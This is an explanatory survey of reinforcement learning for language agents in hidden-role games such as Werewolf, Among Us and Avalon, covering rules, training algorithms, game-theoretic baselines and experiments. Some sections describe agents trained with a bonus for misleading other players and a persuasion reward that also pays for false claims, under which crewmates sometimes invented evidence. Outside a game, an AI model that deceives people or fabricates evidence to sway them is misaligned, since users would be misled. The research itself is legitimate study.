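# Multi-agent reinforcement learning of language agents in hidden-role and social deduction games

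## The games and the basics of training a language model to play them

In a social deduction game, or hidden-role game, players hold secret roles and must infer one another's roles from talk, actions and votes. The best-known example is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986 while he was a psychology student at Moscow State University. Andrew Plotkin gave it a werewolf theme in 1997, and many people now know it as Werewolf.

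Since 2023, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train language models on games of this kind. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model plays, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring play more likely. These games are a rare case in which players must speak freely but the rules determine who won. Most other attempts to train social skill rely on a second language model as judge. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* that this is expensive and noisy, and that the trained model can learn to exploit the judge.

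In all these games, a small informed team plays against a larger team that knows little. Members of the small team (werewolves, imposters, spies) usually know one another and must avoid discovery, while the larger team (villagers, crewmates) must find them. Each player has some private information. The players talk publicly and then make a group decision, usually by vote. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can therefore win alone, because a player who has worked everything out still needs the others to act on it.

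### Four games

**Werewolf** alternates between night and day. In the six-player version that He and colleagues use, two Werewolves face a Seer, a Witch and two plain Villagers. At night the Werewolves choose a victim, and the Seer checks whether one player is a Werewolf. The Witch has two single-use potions, one to rescue the victim and one to poison a player of her choice. During the day the players learn who died, every living player speaks once, and the player with the most votes dies. The Seer, Witch and Villagers win together when no Werewolf remains, and the Werewolves win when they equal or outnumber the other players. Other versions replace the Witch with a Doctor or Guardian, who protects one player each night.

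Werewolf players have little evidence besides what others say. They see who died and who voted for whom, and only the Seer sees the results of the night checks. The text version in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) leaves out the tone, facial expressions and body language that players would have in person.

**Among Us**, a video game, gives players much more evidence. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) rebuilds it as text on a small grid of rooms. Crewmates do tasks while an imposter tries to kill them. Players see who is in their room and who is leaving it, except for crewmates working on a task, who see nothing. When someone reports a body, all the survivors meet, speak twice each and vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates win by finishing every task or ejecting the imposter,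 and the imposter wins once the crewmates no longer outnumber it. Sarkar and colleagues contrast this with Mafia, whose statements they call "unfalsifiable". That is a little strong, since a voting record can contradict a player, but only the real Seer knows for certain that a rival claim to be the Seer is false. In Among Us, another player may have seen whether a claim such as "Green was leaving the room with the body" is true.

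**Avalon** has missions instead of killings. In the five-player form, Merlin and two Servants of Arthur are good, and the Assassin and the Minion of Mordred are evil. A leader proposes a team, everyone votes on it, and the chosen members secretly pass or fail the mission. A single fail is usually enough for the mission to fail, and only the number of fails is made public. Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, evil can still win if the Assassin correctly guesses who Merlin is in one attempt. Merlin knows who the evil players are, so he has to guide the others without making his knowledge obvious. Players can draw almost logical deductions from mission results. For example, if a two-player mission fails, at least one of the pair is evil. Avalon is a variant of an older game, The Resistance, which has no Merlin. The detailed rules differ between studies. After five rejected teams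 in a row, the fifth goes ahead automatically in the Avalon of Zhang and colleagues, whereas the spies win in the Resistance of He and colleagues.

**One Night Ultimate Werewolf** has one night, one discussion and one vote, and players' roles can be swapped during the night. The Robber may swap roles with another player and look at the new one. The Troublemaker swaps two other players' roles without looking. What a player learns privately can therefore be out of date within minutes. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested its players on a deal in which the Seer checks Player 4 and sees a Werewolf. The Robber then swaps with Player 4 and becomes the Werewolf, and the Troublemaker moves the Seer's own card to someone else. If the Seer honestly reports what she saw, the village will suspect Player 4, who is no longer the Werewolf.

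### One round of Werewolf

He and colleagues logged a six-player game in which a trained model played all four villagers. On the first day the Seer, Michelle, said she had inspected Donald and he was not a Werewolf. She added that it looked suspicious that Kathleen and Laura were pushing the others to target Shirley.

Jeffrey, another villager, knows before anyone speaks that two of the five other players are Werewolves, so each is one with probability 2/5. If he believes Michelle, then she and Donald are not Werewolves, and the Werewolves are two of Kathleen, Laura and Shirley. Werewolves know each other and have little reason to attack a partner, so the most likely pair is Kathleen and Laura, who are both attacking Shirley.

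A Werewolf could have made the same speech, so he has to judge whether to believe Michelle. Jin and colleagues describe a player's beliefs with Bayes' rule. The new belief in an assignment of roles is proportional to the old belief times the probability that this assignment would have produced what the player has just heard. As an invented example, suppose Michelle is the Seer with prior probability 1/5 and a Werewolf with probability 2/5. Suppose also that a real Seer announces a check 60 percent of the time, a Werewolf fakes one 10 percent of the time, and nobody else does. Then Michelle is the Seer with probability 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04), or 75 percent. If Werewolves fake checks 30 percent of the time, the probability drops to 50 percent. The claim becomes weaker evidence as Werewolves learn to fake it, which matters a good deal when both sides are in training.

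A villager like Michelle has to persuade other players how to vote as well as infer the roles correctly. Six players vote in this game, four villagers and two Werewolves. If the villagers had split evenly between Kathleen and Laura, the Werewolves could have forced a three-way tie by both voting for Shirley. Instead, the other villagers repeated most of Michelle's speech, and all four voted for Kathleen, who was a Werewolf. The village went on to win.

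### The formal model

Sarkar and colleagues write such a game as a partially observable Markov game with a question added. In a Markov game, the current state and the players' actions fix the odds of the next state. "Partially observable" means that each player sees only part of that state. Their version is a tuple:

(n, S, A, P, r, O, γ, Q, q)

Here n is the number of players, S the set of possible states (including hidden facts), A the set of joint actions, and P the probability of moving from one state to another. The function r gives each player a reward, O determines what each player observes, and γ discounts later rewards. The additions are Q, the set of possible answers to a question (in this case "who is the imposter?"), and q, the correct answer. Players answer by voting, so answering is itself an action.

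Player i sees only part of the state and acts on a personal history τᵢ of everything it has observed, heard and done. Its policy, πᵢ(a | τᵢ), gives the probability of each action a after that history. When the policy is a language model, the history is text and the action is the next token or string of tokens. A researcher can then easily measure the model's beliefs at any point in a discussion by computing πᵢ(q | τᵢ), the probability that the model would vote for the true imposter.

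The model fits a game with one imposter best. With two Werewolves, a vote for either is correct, and in One Night Ultimate Werewolf a player can be wrong even about its own role. Jin and colleagues therefore instead model that game as a game tree with separate phases for night, discussion and voting. Each player's belief covers everyone's roles at once, including its own.

### Prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning

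A language model can play any of these games without being trained to. The prompt contains the rules, the model's role and the conversation so far, and the model writes the next move. The prompt can also include advice, such as the strategy playbook that He and colleagues had GPT-5 write for each game. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the advice affects play only while it is in the prompt. Training changes the weights, so the model plays differently when given the same prompt.

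Some systems mix the two. Jin and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train only a small policy that picks a tactic for each speech, such as honest evidence or deceptive accusation. Zhang and colleagues have a large fixed model draft each speech and a small trained model rewrite it. So "the trained player" can refer to different components in different studies.

Training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats SFT as the stage that teaches format and the basics of following instructions. For their examples, He and colleagues used only the winners' turns from 292 games won by three stronger models. Imitation is limited because the examples include whatever mistakes the winners made.

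Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a reward. An outcome reward depends only on the result, typically +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, while a dense reward arrives during the game, for example after each message. The model also needs opponents. In self-play, it faces current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Sarkar and colleagues train crewmates and imposters this way, each against earlier versions of the other. In the main setting used by He and colleagues, the learning model instead holds one seat, frozen copies of its SFT version fill its teammates' seats, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, plays the other side.

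A win is weak evidence that an action was good if the player was likely to win anyway, so the algorithms use the action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates the expected outcome with a second network, the value function, which learns to predict the reward still to come. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set fraction (often 20 percent), moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective, which discourages large updates.

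GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives two reasons. The value network is usually about as large as the model itself, which costs memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another:

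advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

He and colleagues have the model play the same deal of Werewolf eight times, with seats and roles fixed. The games diverge because the model samples its words at random. Suppose it wins two and loses six, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The mean reward is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5. Each win is 1.5 above the mean and each loss is 0.5 below it, so the variance is (2 × 1.5² + 6 × 0.5²)/8 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.866.

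| Result | Playouts | Reward | Advantage of every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 2 | +1 | 1.5 / 0.866 ≈ +1.73 |
| Lost | 6 | −1 | −0.5 / 0.866 ≈ −0.58 |

Each speech, vote and night action that the model made in a winning playout gets an advantage of +1.73, and each one in a losing playout gets −0.58. Rarer results get more weight, so with a single win in eight, the winning turns would get about +2.65. If all eight playouts end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that deal. Opponents that always win or always lose are therefore of little use for this kind of training.

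A win-or-loss reward doesn't require a model to write readable English. To keep the language readable, researchers add a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, often the SFT version. In the form common with PPO, the penalty for a token is a coefficient times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its probability under the reference model. With a coefficient of 0.02, a token that training has made four times as likely gets a penalty of about 0.03. That is small next to a reward of 1, but the penalties add up over a long speech. When Sarkar and colleagues set the coefficient too low, their models produced random tokens in the discussions.

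### Which message deserves the credit?

A weakness of the GRPO example is that it assigns one advantage to the whole playout, so it can penalize good moves and reinforce bad ones. Suppose Jeffrey works out on the first day that Kathleen is a Werewolf and gives good reasons, but the others ignore him and the village loses. GRPO then makes his speech less likely. If he accuses an innocent player in another playout, and the village wins because the others outvote him, GRPO makes that mistaken accusation more likely.

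This is the credit assignment problem, which also arises outside games. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 56 methods for handling it in language models, only four of which concern several interacting agents. Hidden-role games combine several of the difficulties in that survey. A wrong accusation may be a poor decision or the best guess available to a player who lacked information, and the final score does not distinguish the two. There is no way to check in isolation whether a remark was helpful, as there often is for a step in a mathematical argument. A speech also affects the result only by changing how other players behave.

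Averaging over many games helps, but slowly. Suppose one kind of speech raises the village's chance of winning from 25 to 35 percent, which would be a large effect for a single speech. With rewards of +1 and −1, it takes roughly 170 playouts with the speech and 170 without for the difference in average reward to reach twice its standard error. Every other turn also adds its own noise.

A cleaner test is to replay the game many times from just before the speech, sometimes with the speech and sometimes with an alternative. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the speech's effect, provided that the restored state is the same and both branches continue under the same conditions. With transcripts alone, it can be impossible to tell even whether the speech helped or hurt. These games suit such tests better than tasks like web browsing because a game engine can restore its state fairly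 easily. However, every replay requires running several language models to the end of the game.

Most training methods use rewards that are easier to compute. Jin and colleagues give every decision in a won game +1 and every decision in a lost game −1, and He and colleagues also rely on the game's result, spread over many playouts. Sarkar and colleagues add a dense reward for messages that raise the other crewmates' belief in the true imposter's guilt. This reward scores individual messages, but it rewards any message that persuades, including a false one.

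## Theory, and learning agents that did not use free language

### Voting at random

A win rate in one of these games is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is a village that ignores all discussion and eliminates a random living player each day. *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) calculates how often such a village wins when there are no special roles, the game starts with a day, and the hidden side kills one villager each night.

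With one werewolf among five players, the village gets two votes. The first misses the werewolf with probability 4/5. The werewolf then kills someone, leaving three players, and the second vote misses with probability 2/3. The werewolf wins if both votes miss, which has probability 8/15, so the village wins with probability 7/15, or about 47 percent.

With more werewolves it is easier to work backwards from small games. Let v(n, m) be the village's chance with n players alive, m of them werewolves:

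v(n, m) = (m/n) · v(n − 2, m − 1) + ((n − m)/n) · v(n − 2, m)

The chance is 1 when no werewolves remain and 0 once they are a majority.

| Players alive | Werewolves | Village's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15 (47%) |
| 5 | 2 | 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15 (13%) |
| 7 | 2 | 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35 (23%) |

The six-player Werewolf of the previous section starts with a night, so the first vote is usually among five players, two of them werewolves. Without the Seer and the Witch, the villagers would win only 13 percent of those games under random voting.

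The baseline also changes sharply with the number of players. Under Migdał's rules, adding a villager to a four-player game with one werewolf raises the werewolf's chance of winning from 3/8 to 8/15, because the village still gets two votes and each is more likely to eliminate an innocent player. Win rates from games of different sizes can therefore be compared only after calculating the baseline for each.

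### What a detective changes

Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (*Mafia*, 2008) proved that neither side can improve on random voting when nobody has a special role. The villagers can always force a lottery in which everyone announces a random number at the same moment and the sum determines the victim, because they have enough votes to enforce the result. The hidden side can force one too, because its members can follow whatever procedure the villagers adopt and so look identical to them.

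In a game with R players, the mafia and the town have comparable chances of winning when the number of mafia members, M, is on the order of √R, so a fairly small mafia can compete with a large town. In simulations, the chances were even when M was about 0.643√R, or 64 mafia members among 10,000 players. The proof uses the quantity M(M − 1)/R, whose expected value stays the same from one round to the next. If the mafia starts with η√R members, this quantity starts at about η², whatever the value of R.

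This gives a baseline for judging discussion. If villagers without a detective win 47 percent of games with one werewolf among five players, their discussion has not helped them, and if they win fewer, they would do better to draw lots. To beat the baseline, they need information, such as a detective's check, something a witness saw, or a slip by the hidden side.

Adding a single detective, called the Seer in Werewolf, changes the scaling. Braverman and colleagues showed that the mafia then needs a fixed share of the whole town to have a comparable chance of winning. The detective's most useful knowledge is who is innocent. A detective who only hunted mafia members would find perhaps half of them before dying, and the other half would still beat a town that votes at random. In their strategy, the detective instead sends an encrypted list of confirmed citizens to the people on it, then asks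 the town to vote the detective out. The elimination reveals the detective's role, which proves the list is genuine. The listed citizens can then coordinate in secret, as the mafia does.

That strategy gives a bound on the town's chances but may not be optimal. In *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, Brand (2026) found the first provably optimal strategy for games with a detective, in the case of one detective and one mafia member. On the first day, all players post messages through a cryptographic protocol that hides who sent which. The detective's message contains a random ordering of the other players, encrypted so that the town can reveal it one name at a time. Each day the town eliminates the next living player from the front of the list, while the detective checks players from the back. The town therefore never votes out the detective or anyone the detective has cleared, and the mafia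 member never learns whom to kill.

In a five-player game, the mafia member beats this strategy only if the first vote misses (3/4), the night's victim is the detective (1/3), and the second vote misses (2/3). If the detective survives the night, one more check identifies the mafia member. The mafia therefore wins with probability 1/6, and the village wins 83 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent without a detective. In larger games with n players, the mafia's chance of winning is roughly 1/n for odd n and 1.5/n for even n. Without a detective, it falls only as 1/√n.

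### Why players need not believe one another

Unlike Brand's villagers, who can use signatures and encryption, ordinary players have only what game theorists call cheap talk: messages that don't directly affect payoffs, don't commit the speaker to anything and can't be verified. One possible result is a babbling equilibrium, in which the villagers ignore every claim because none is informative, and nobody gains by making an informative claim because the villagers would ignore it. *Going Public* (2026), which studies talk before collective decisions, notes that such an equilibrium always exists in its model, whether messages are public or private.

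Players' claims become credible when a liar risks being contradicted. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two good players and one bad one, who talk and then elect a winner by majority vote. The good team can win at most two thirds of the time, because the bad player can say whatever a good player would say. Now suppose the only change is that the two good role cards carry different labels, A and B, so each good player knows the other's label. When everyone announces a label, the bad player has to duplicate one of them or say something that no good player would say. Either way, the good players can identify someone who is certainly good, so they always win.

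### Equilibrium when roles are hidden

Carminati and colleagues also gave the first general definition of optimal play in these games, which they call a hidden-role equilibrium. The majority side chooses its best joint strategy, assuming that the hidden side knows this strategy and responds as well as possible. Nash equilibrium is too weak here because it requires only that no single player can gain by deviating, so a team can be stuck with a bad plan that no member can improve alone.

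The order in which the sides commit matters because, if the hidden side had to commit first, the majority side could plan to open the game by announcing a passphrase that the hidden players didn't know, which would immediately make the roles public.

Private communication can help the majority side win more often. In one example game, five players, one of them a secret adversary, simultaneously choose 0 or 1, and the majority side wins only if all five choices match. Planning in public doesn't help because the adversary hears the plan and picks the other number, so the majority side can do no better than choose at random and win 1 time in 16. With private channels, it can win 1 time in 6.

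Private channels also make optimal play easier to compute. One can imagine a trusted mediator who hears everyone's information and privately recommends an action to each player. Hidden players may lie to the mediator, but only with reports that a good player could also have sent. This reduces the problem to a two-player game, and cryptographic protocols can then replace the mediator as long as good players are a majority. If the number of players is fixed and the hidden side acts as a single player, the computation takes polynomial time. With only public talk, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

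Carminati and colleagues used the method to solve small versions of Avalon exactly:

| Version of Avalon | Good team's chance, 5 players | Good team's chance, 6 players |
|---|---|---|
| No special roles (The Resistance) | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin, plus one evil player (Mordred) he cannot see | 41.0% | 52.5% |

Five-player Avalon has three good players, so an Assassin who guesses at random finds Merlin a third of the time, and the good team can never win more than two thirds of games. The win rate in the Merlin row is exactly that limit. With perfect play, the good team uses Merlin's knowledge to win the missions in every game, and the Assassin learns nothing about who Merlin is. But the messages that achieve this look like a cryptographic protocol, and people at a table could not produce them.

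### DeepRole: Avalon without talking

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, a program that plays five-player Avalon using only proposals, votes and mission choices. It uses counterfactual regret minimization, a method that had worked well in poker. The program repeatedly plays against itself, adds up how much better each alternative action would have done, and makes the better alternatives more likely.

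Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ situations that a player could tell apart, so DeepRole looks only a limited distance ahead. At that limit, one of 45 neural networks estimates each side's chance of winning. DeepRole also keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible role assignments. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule and then sets the probability to zero for any assignment that the mission results rule out.

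DeepRole played 2,189 games with people on a popular Avalon website. When the other four players were human, DeepRole won 60.0 percent of games and a human won 48.1 percent. DeepRole's figure comes from only 80 games, and the gap is about twice its standard error. When the other four players were copies of DeepRole, a fifth copy won 46.9 percent and a human won 38.8 percent, and both figures come from far more games.

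The humans could chat, but DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages. Its results show that Avalon's public record contains a lot of evidence; a silent Werewolf player would have much less. Even in Avalon, silence probably hurts the good team, because a Merlin who cannot speak has few ways to guide his teammates. When all five players were copies of DeepRole, the good team won 34.4 percent of games, about half the 66.7 percent possible with ideal private communication. Imperfect play and small differences in the rules may explain part of that gap.

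### Hidden Agenda: one game, three outcomes

Counterfactual regret minimization needs an explicit model of the game. In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) instead trained neural networks by trial and error in a two-dimensional world similar to Among Us. Four crewmates collect fuel while one imposter tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. Each vote lasts 25 time steps, during which players can see one another's current choices and change their own. These votes are their only explicit means of communication.

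With standard reinforcement learning, all ten training runs ended with the imposter winning, mostly by freezing the crew. The researchers then added two aids that used the true roles during training but not in play. One gave the value function access to the roles, and the other trained each network to predict who the imposter was. Of ten runs with these aids, three ended with the crew winning mainly by vote, two with the crew winning mainly by finishing its task, and five with the imposter winning by freezing the crew.

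The researchers call these outcomes equilibria but say they are not Nash equilibria. Whichever side pulled ahead early won so efficiently that the other got too little signal to learn how to counter it. Another random seed can reverse the winner, so a single training run is weak evidence about a game or a method.

In the runs that the crew won by finishing its task, crewmates worked in pairs and tended to vote with their partners. Crewmates could not explain their votes. One who had seen the imposter fire could vote against it repeatedly, but could not report where this happened or answer a false accusation.

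### A bonus for misleading others

Neither of these systems had a reward for deception itself. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, added one, which they call Bayesian Belief Manipulation. In their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to safety, one red soldier tries to find and kill him, and a neutral green player cuts wood. Red gets a bonus of −log ρ for each action, where

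ρ = (probability of the action given the player's true role) / (average probability of the action over all roles, weighted by the observer's beliefs)

This ratio is the factor by which the action would change a Bayesian observer's belief in the player's true role. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blue soldier thinks a player is red with 20 percent probability. Red players would fire half the time and others 5 percent of the time, so the average probability of firing is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. If the player is red, firing gives ρ = 0.5 / 0.14 ≈ 3.6, which raises the blue soldier's belief to 71 percent, and the bonus is about −1.3. If red players would walk to a tree 10 percent of the time and others 35 percent, walking there gives ρ = 1/3, which lowers the belief to 7 percent, and the bonus is about +1.1. Since soldiers see only nearby tiles, the red player also has to estimate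 what the observer thinks the red player has seen.

Blue soldiers gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 when they trained against red players with the bonus, and 0.707 against red players without it. Guessing from team sizes alone would give 0.659, so deception seems to have made blue's guesses less accurate than if it had observed nothing. However, the 95 percent intervals, ±0.08 and ±0.07, overlap, and each figure averages only four runs. Misleading blue about roles was of limited help in killing the general, since red's score improved from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale where a loss is −10, and red still lost most of its games.

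Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. The green player did, perhaps because red had started to imitate green and blue had begun to attack both. The players deceived only through how they moved and shot. The researchers had also built a voting system, but dropped it because the players never learned to use it well. Later work gives language models a similar reward for statements that change other players' beliefs.

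### What theory leaves open

Migdał left debate out of his model because it is hard to formalize, and the results that include talk cover narrow cases. Brand's proof does not extend to two mafia members, since one can pose as a villager while the other poses as the detective. *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) computed an equilibrium for Werewolf with a Seer under a special rule that simplifies the game. Jin and colleagues derived equilibria for One Night Ultimate Werewolf with three players, two Werewolves and a Robber.

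Public conversation is the least understood form of communication in these games, though it is the one people and language models use. Carminati and colleagues do not know whether any finite computation can find the best strategy when all talk is public. Researchers can avoid this problem by limiting speech to a short list of strategies, which makes game-solving methods usable again but leaves out everything else a sentence can convey.

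Messages in these theoretical models also differ from English sentences because they are arbitrary symbols whose meaning comes only from the players' strategies. Language models start with the ordinary meanings of words and with habits of trust and politeness learned from human text, so they don't begin by babbling. They may also act on claims that an ideal player would ignore. The proof that random voting is optimal holds only if the hidden side imitates villagers perfectly. A language model playing a werewolf might give itself away through its wording, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

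## Rewarding messages that change beliefs: the Among Us experiment

Sarkar and colleagues wanted a language model to learn useful discussion in Among Us without transcripts of people playing, so they applied reinforcement learning to its messages. Cicero, an earlier program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, needed a large collection of human games and used reinforcement learning to choose moves, but not to directly control the wording of its messages.

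The result of a game gives little information about which messages helped. But every crewmate has to work out who the imposter is, and the game engine has the correct answer. Training can therefore score a model's answer at any point in a discussion, and score a message by how much it changes the crewmates' answers. The first score trains what the researchers call listening, and the second trains speaking.

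### The game and the model

Four crewmates and one imposter play on a grid of three to six rooms, and each crewmate has three to five tasks to finish. At each step, a player picks from a list of legal actions, each represented by a single token. Because a player doing a task looks the same as a player waiting, the imposter can pretend to work by standing still. After each kill, the imposter has to wait before it can kill again.

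Messages in a meeting can be at most 20 tokens long, roughly the length of the longest ready-made message in the original game's "quick chat" menu. If the vote is tied or abstaining wins, everyone stays in the game.

With five players, the crew has almost no room for error. The first kill leaves three crewmates and the imposter. If the players then eject a crewmate, two crewmates remain, and the next kill ends the game before anyone can call another meeting. As a rough baseline for the results below, a crew that ejected one of the four remaining players at random would win 25 percent of the time, plus any games it won by finishing its tasks.

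The players are copies of RWKV, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the game has lasted. In a transformer, the more common design, the computation per token grows with the length of the text. This difference matters because one player's record of a game often runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Each model trained in under 48 hours on a single graphics processor. The researchers chose 1.5 billion parameters because larger versions were only slightly better at guessing the imposter.

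### Polling and listening

Before the discussion and between messages, the game engine asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for if it had to vote now. The poll has no effect on the game. The probability the model gives to voting for the true imposter counts as the crewmate's belief.

The listening loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

listening loss = −log π(q | τ)

Here q is again the correct vote and τ is the crewmate's history. A crewmate that gives the true imposter a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss. This is ordinary supervised learning in which the game engine supplies the correct answer, so no human examples are needed. The method requires a question whose answer the trainer knows. Hidden-role games always provide one, but most conversations don't.

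A player's vote probabilities can differ from its beliefs. A player that is only trying to win should always vote for its strongest suspect, even if that suspect is just slightly more suspicious than the rest. The logarithmic loss counteracts this, because its average is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. If a crewmate's evidence points to the real imposter in 70 percent of such cases, the best probability to give that suspect is 0.7. This is a good reason to read the polls as beliefs, although the reward for winning acts on the same votes and may distort them. In their poster for the study, Sarkar and colleagues call the vote probability a "proxy" for belief.

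The poll before the first message trains the model to interpret what it saw while moving around. A crewmate that witnessed a kill, for example, should be nearly certain who the impostor is. The later polls train it to take account of what other players say.

The researchers also trained one model with the listening loss but no reinforcement learning, on games in which players moved at random and the untrained model wrote the messages. This listening policy can identify imposters fairly well but has not learned which actions are useful. It later serves as a fixed opponent and a fixed teammate.

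### Rewarding the speaker

There is no correct message to imitate, so speaking needs a reward. Let B be the sum of all living crewmates' beliefs in the true imposter. A crewmate that has just spoken receives the change in B since the previous poll:

speaking reward = B(after the message) − B(before the message)

Suppose Purple, a crewmate, makes an accusation and the three living crewmates respond as follows:

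| Crewmate | Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Orange | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Purple (the speaker) | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

Purple receives +0.5 for one message of at most 20 tokens. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, so this reward is a quarter of the difference between winning and losing. The researchers describe the aim as changing the other crewmates' beliefs, but their formula also includes the speaker's. In this example, 0.1 of the reward comes from Purple becoming more confident after its own message.

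Rewarding the level of belief instead of the change would reward a speaker for receptiveness it did not create, as Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, where they use almost the same reward to train models to persuade a simulated listener. If Orange now says "I don't know" and no belief moves, Orange gets nothing, although B is still 1.5. The changes over a whole discussion also add up to the final value of B minus its starting value (ignoring discounting), so padding a conversation with extra messages does not increase the total reward.

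Informed accusations receive more reward on average than random ones, even though the speaker doesn't know who the imposter is. As an invented example, suppose a listener suspects three players equally, and an accusation raises the accused player's probability by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each. A speaker who picks one of the three at random receives an average reward of 1/3 × 0.2 − 2/3 × 0.1 = 0, while one who is right half the time averages 0.05 per listener. Over many games, training therefore favors accusations from players who have learned something, although the trained crewmates sometimes make up evidence.

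Sarkar and colleagues say that this reward models the causal effect of a message. This is partly fair, because the message is the only new information between two polls, but the reward doesn't compare it with other messages the speaker could have sent. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already used such a comparison in simpler games without natural language. Its agents simulated alternative actions and predicted how the other agents would have responded to each.

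Other papers score turns differently. *The Stackelberg Speaker* rewards a message according to the next speaker's reply. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards an agent for the change in the logarithm of its own belief in the right answer, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 earns as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. The Among Us reward is 40 times as large for the second rise as for the first.

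For imposters, the researchers reverse the sign. If the imposter replies to Purple by accusing Blue, and B falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the imposter receives +0.3. The reward doesn't depend on whom the crewmates suspect instead.

### The complete objective

The crewmates' full training objective has five parts, which PPO optimizes together:

| Part | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward: +1 or −1, plus rewards for finishing tasks | Winning | 1 |
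| KL penalty for drifting from the original RWKV model | Keeping messages in English | 0.05 |
| Listening loss | Identifying the imposter | 3.0 |
| Speaking reward | Moving crewmates toward the truth | 1.0 |
| World-modeling loss | Predicting the next observation | 1.0 |

The world-modeling loss is the negative log probability of the game's next observation. Predicting who will be in the room forces a recurrent model to keep relevant details in its summary of the past, though it doesn't win games directly. The loss also preserves the model's ability to write ordinary text, which turned out to matter in discussions.

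The KL term in the published equations has the wrong sign, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method from them. As printed, the term would reward drift, but the accompanying text makes clear that the researchers intended a penalty.

### What each part contributed

To see which parts of the training method mattered, the researchers trained crewmates with different combinations of them, running each version three times from different random seeds. The games had five players, a 2 × 2 grid and four tasks per crewmate. The listening policy played the imposter and one of the crewmates.

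Untrained models, including a version with 7 billion parameters, won less than 20 percent of games. Random ejection would win 25 percent, so their discussions didn't help and may have hurt. Reinforcement learning on the game reward alone did much better than the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding the listening loss raised the win rate sharply again, and adding the speaking reward raised it a little more. The complete method won about twice as often as plain reinforcement learning (the poster's phrase is "nearly doubling", so the ratio is probably slightly under two) and more than three times as often as the 7-billion-parameter untrained model.

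The models trained only on the game reward never learned to find the imposter. Even when training started from the listening policy, which could already find the imposter, it quickly destroyed that ability, and the model ended up voting for every player with equal probability. The trained models' improvement over the untrained ones therefore probably came from moving better and finishing more tasks. The failure to learn voting is a severe case of the credit assignment problem. A single vote affects the result only when the other votes are close, so in most games a good vote and a bad one earn the same reward.

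The study's central idea is that guessing the imposter can provide a dense signal for learning to communicate. The ablation supports this, but most of the benefit came from the supervised part, which gives each model the right answer after every message. The reinforcement learning on messages, the more original part, made a relatively small difference, as Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge. They also noticed that crewmates trained without the speaking reward already wrote coherent messages and often shared their suspicions. The same network guesses the imposter and writes the messages, so a model that has learned to give the player Green a high probability of being the imposter is also more likely to write Green's name.

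There are reasons not to conclude that speaking rewards are useless:

- The comparison changes two things at once. The researchers weighted the listening loss at 3.0 in the complete method but only 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward, because the weight strongly affected stability. Some of the small difference between the two versions, in either direction, could come from that thirtyfold change.
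- No version had the speaking reward without the listening loss, so nobody knows what it does by itself. It might do very little, since there is not much point in rewarding a speaker for moving the beliefs of players who can't interpret evidence.
- There may have been little left to learn about speaking in this game. Simply naming a player tended to make others vote against that player. In one sample discussion, two crewmates just repeat "The Imposter is Player Green" without giving any evidence, and that is enough to win.

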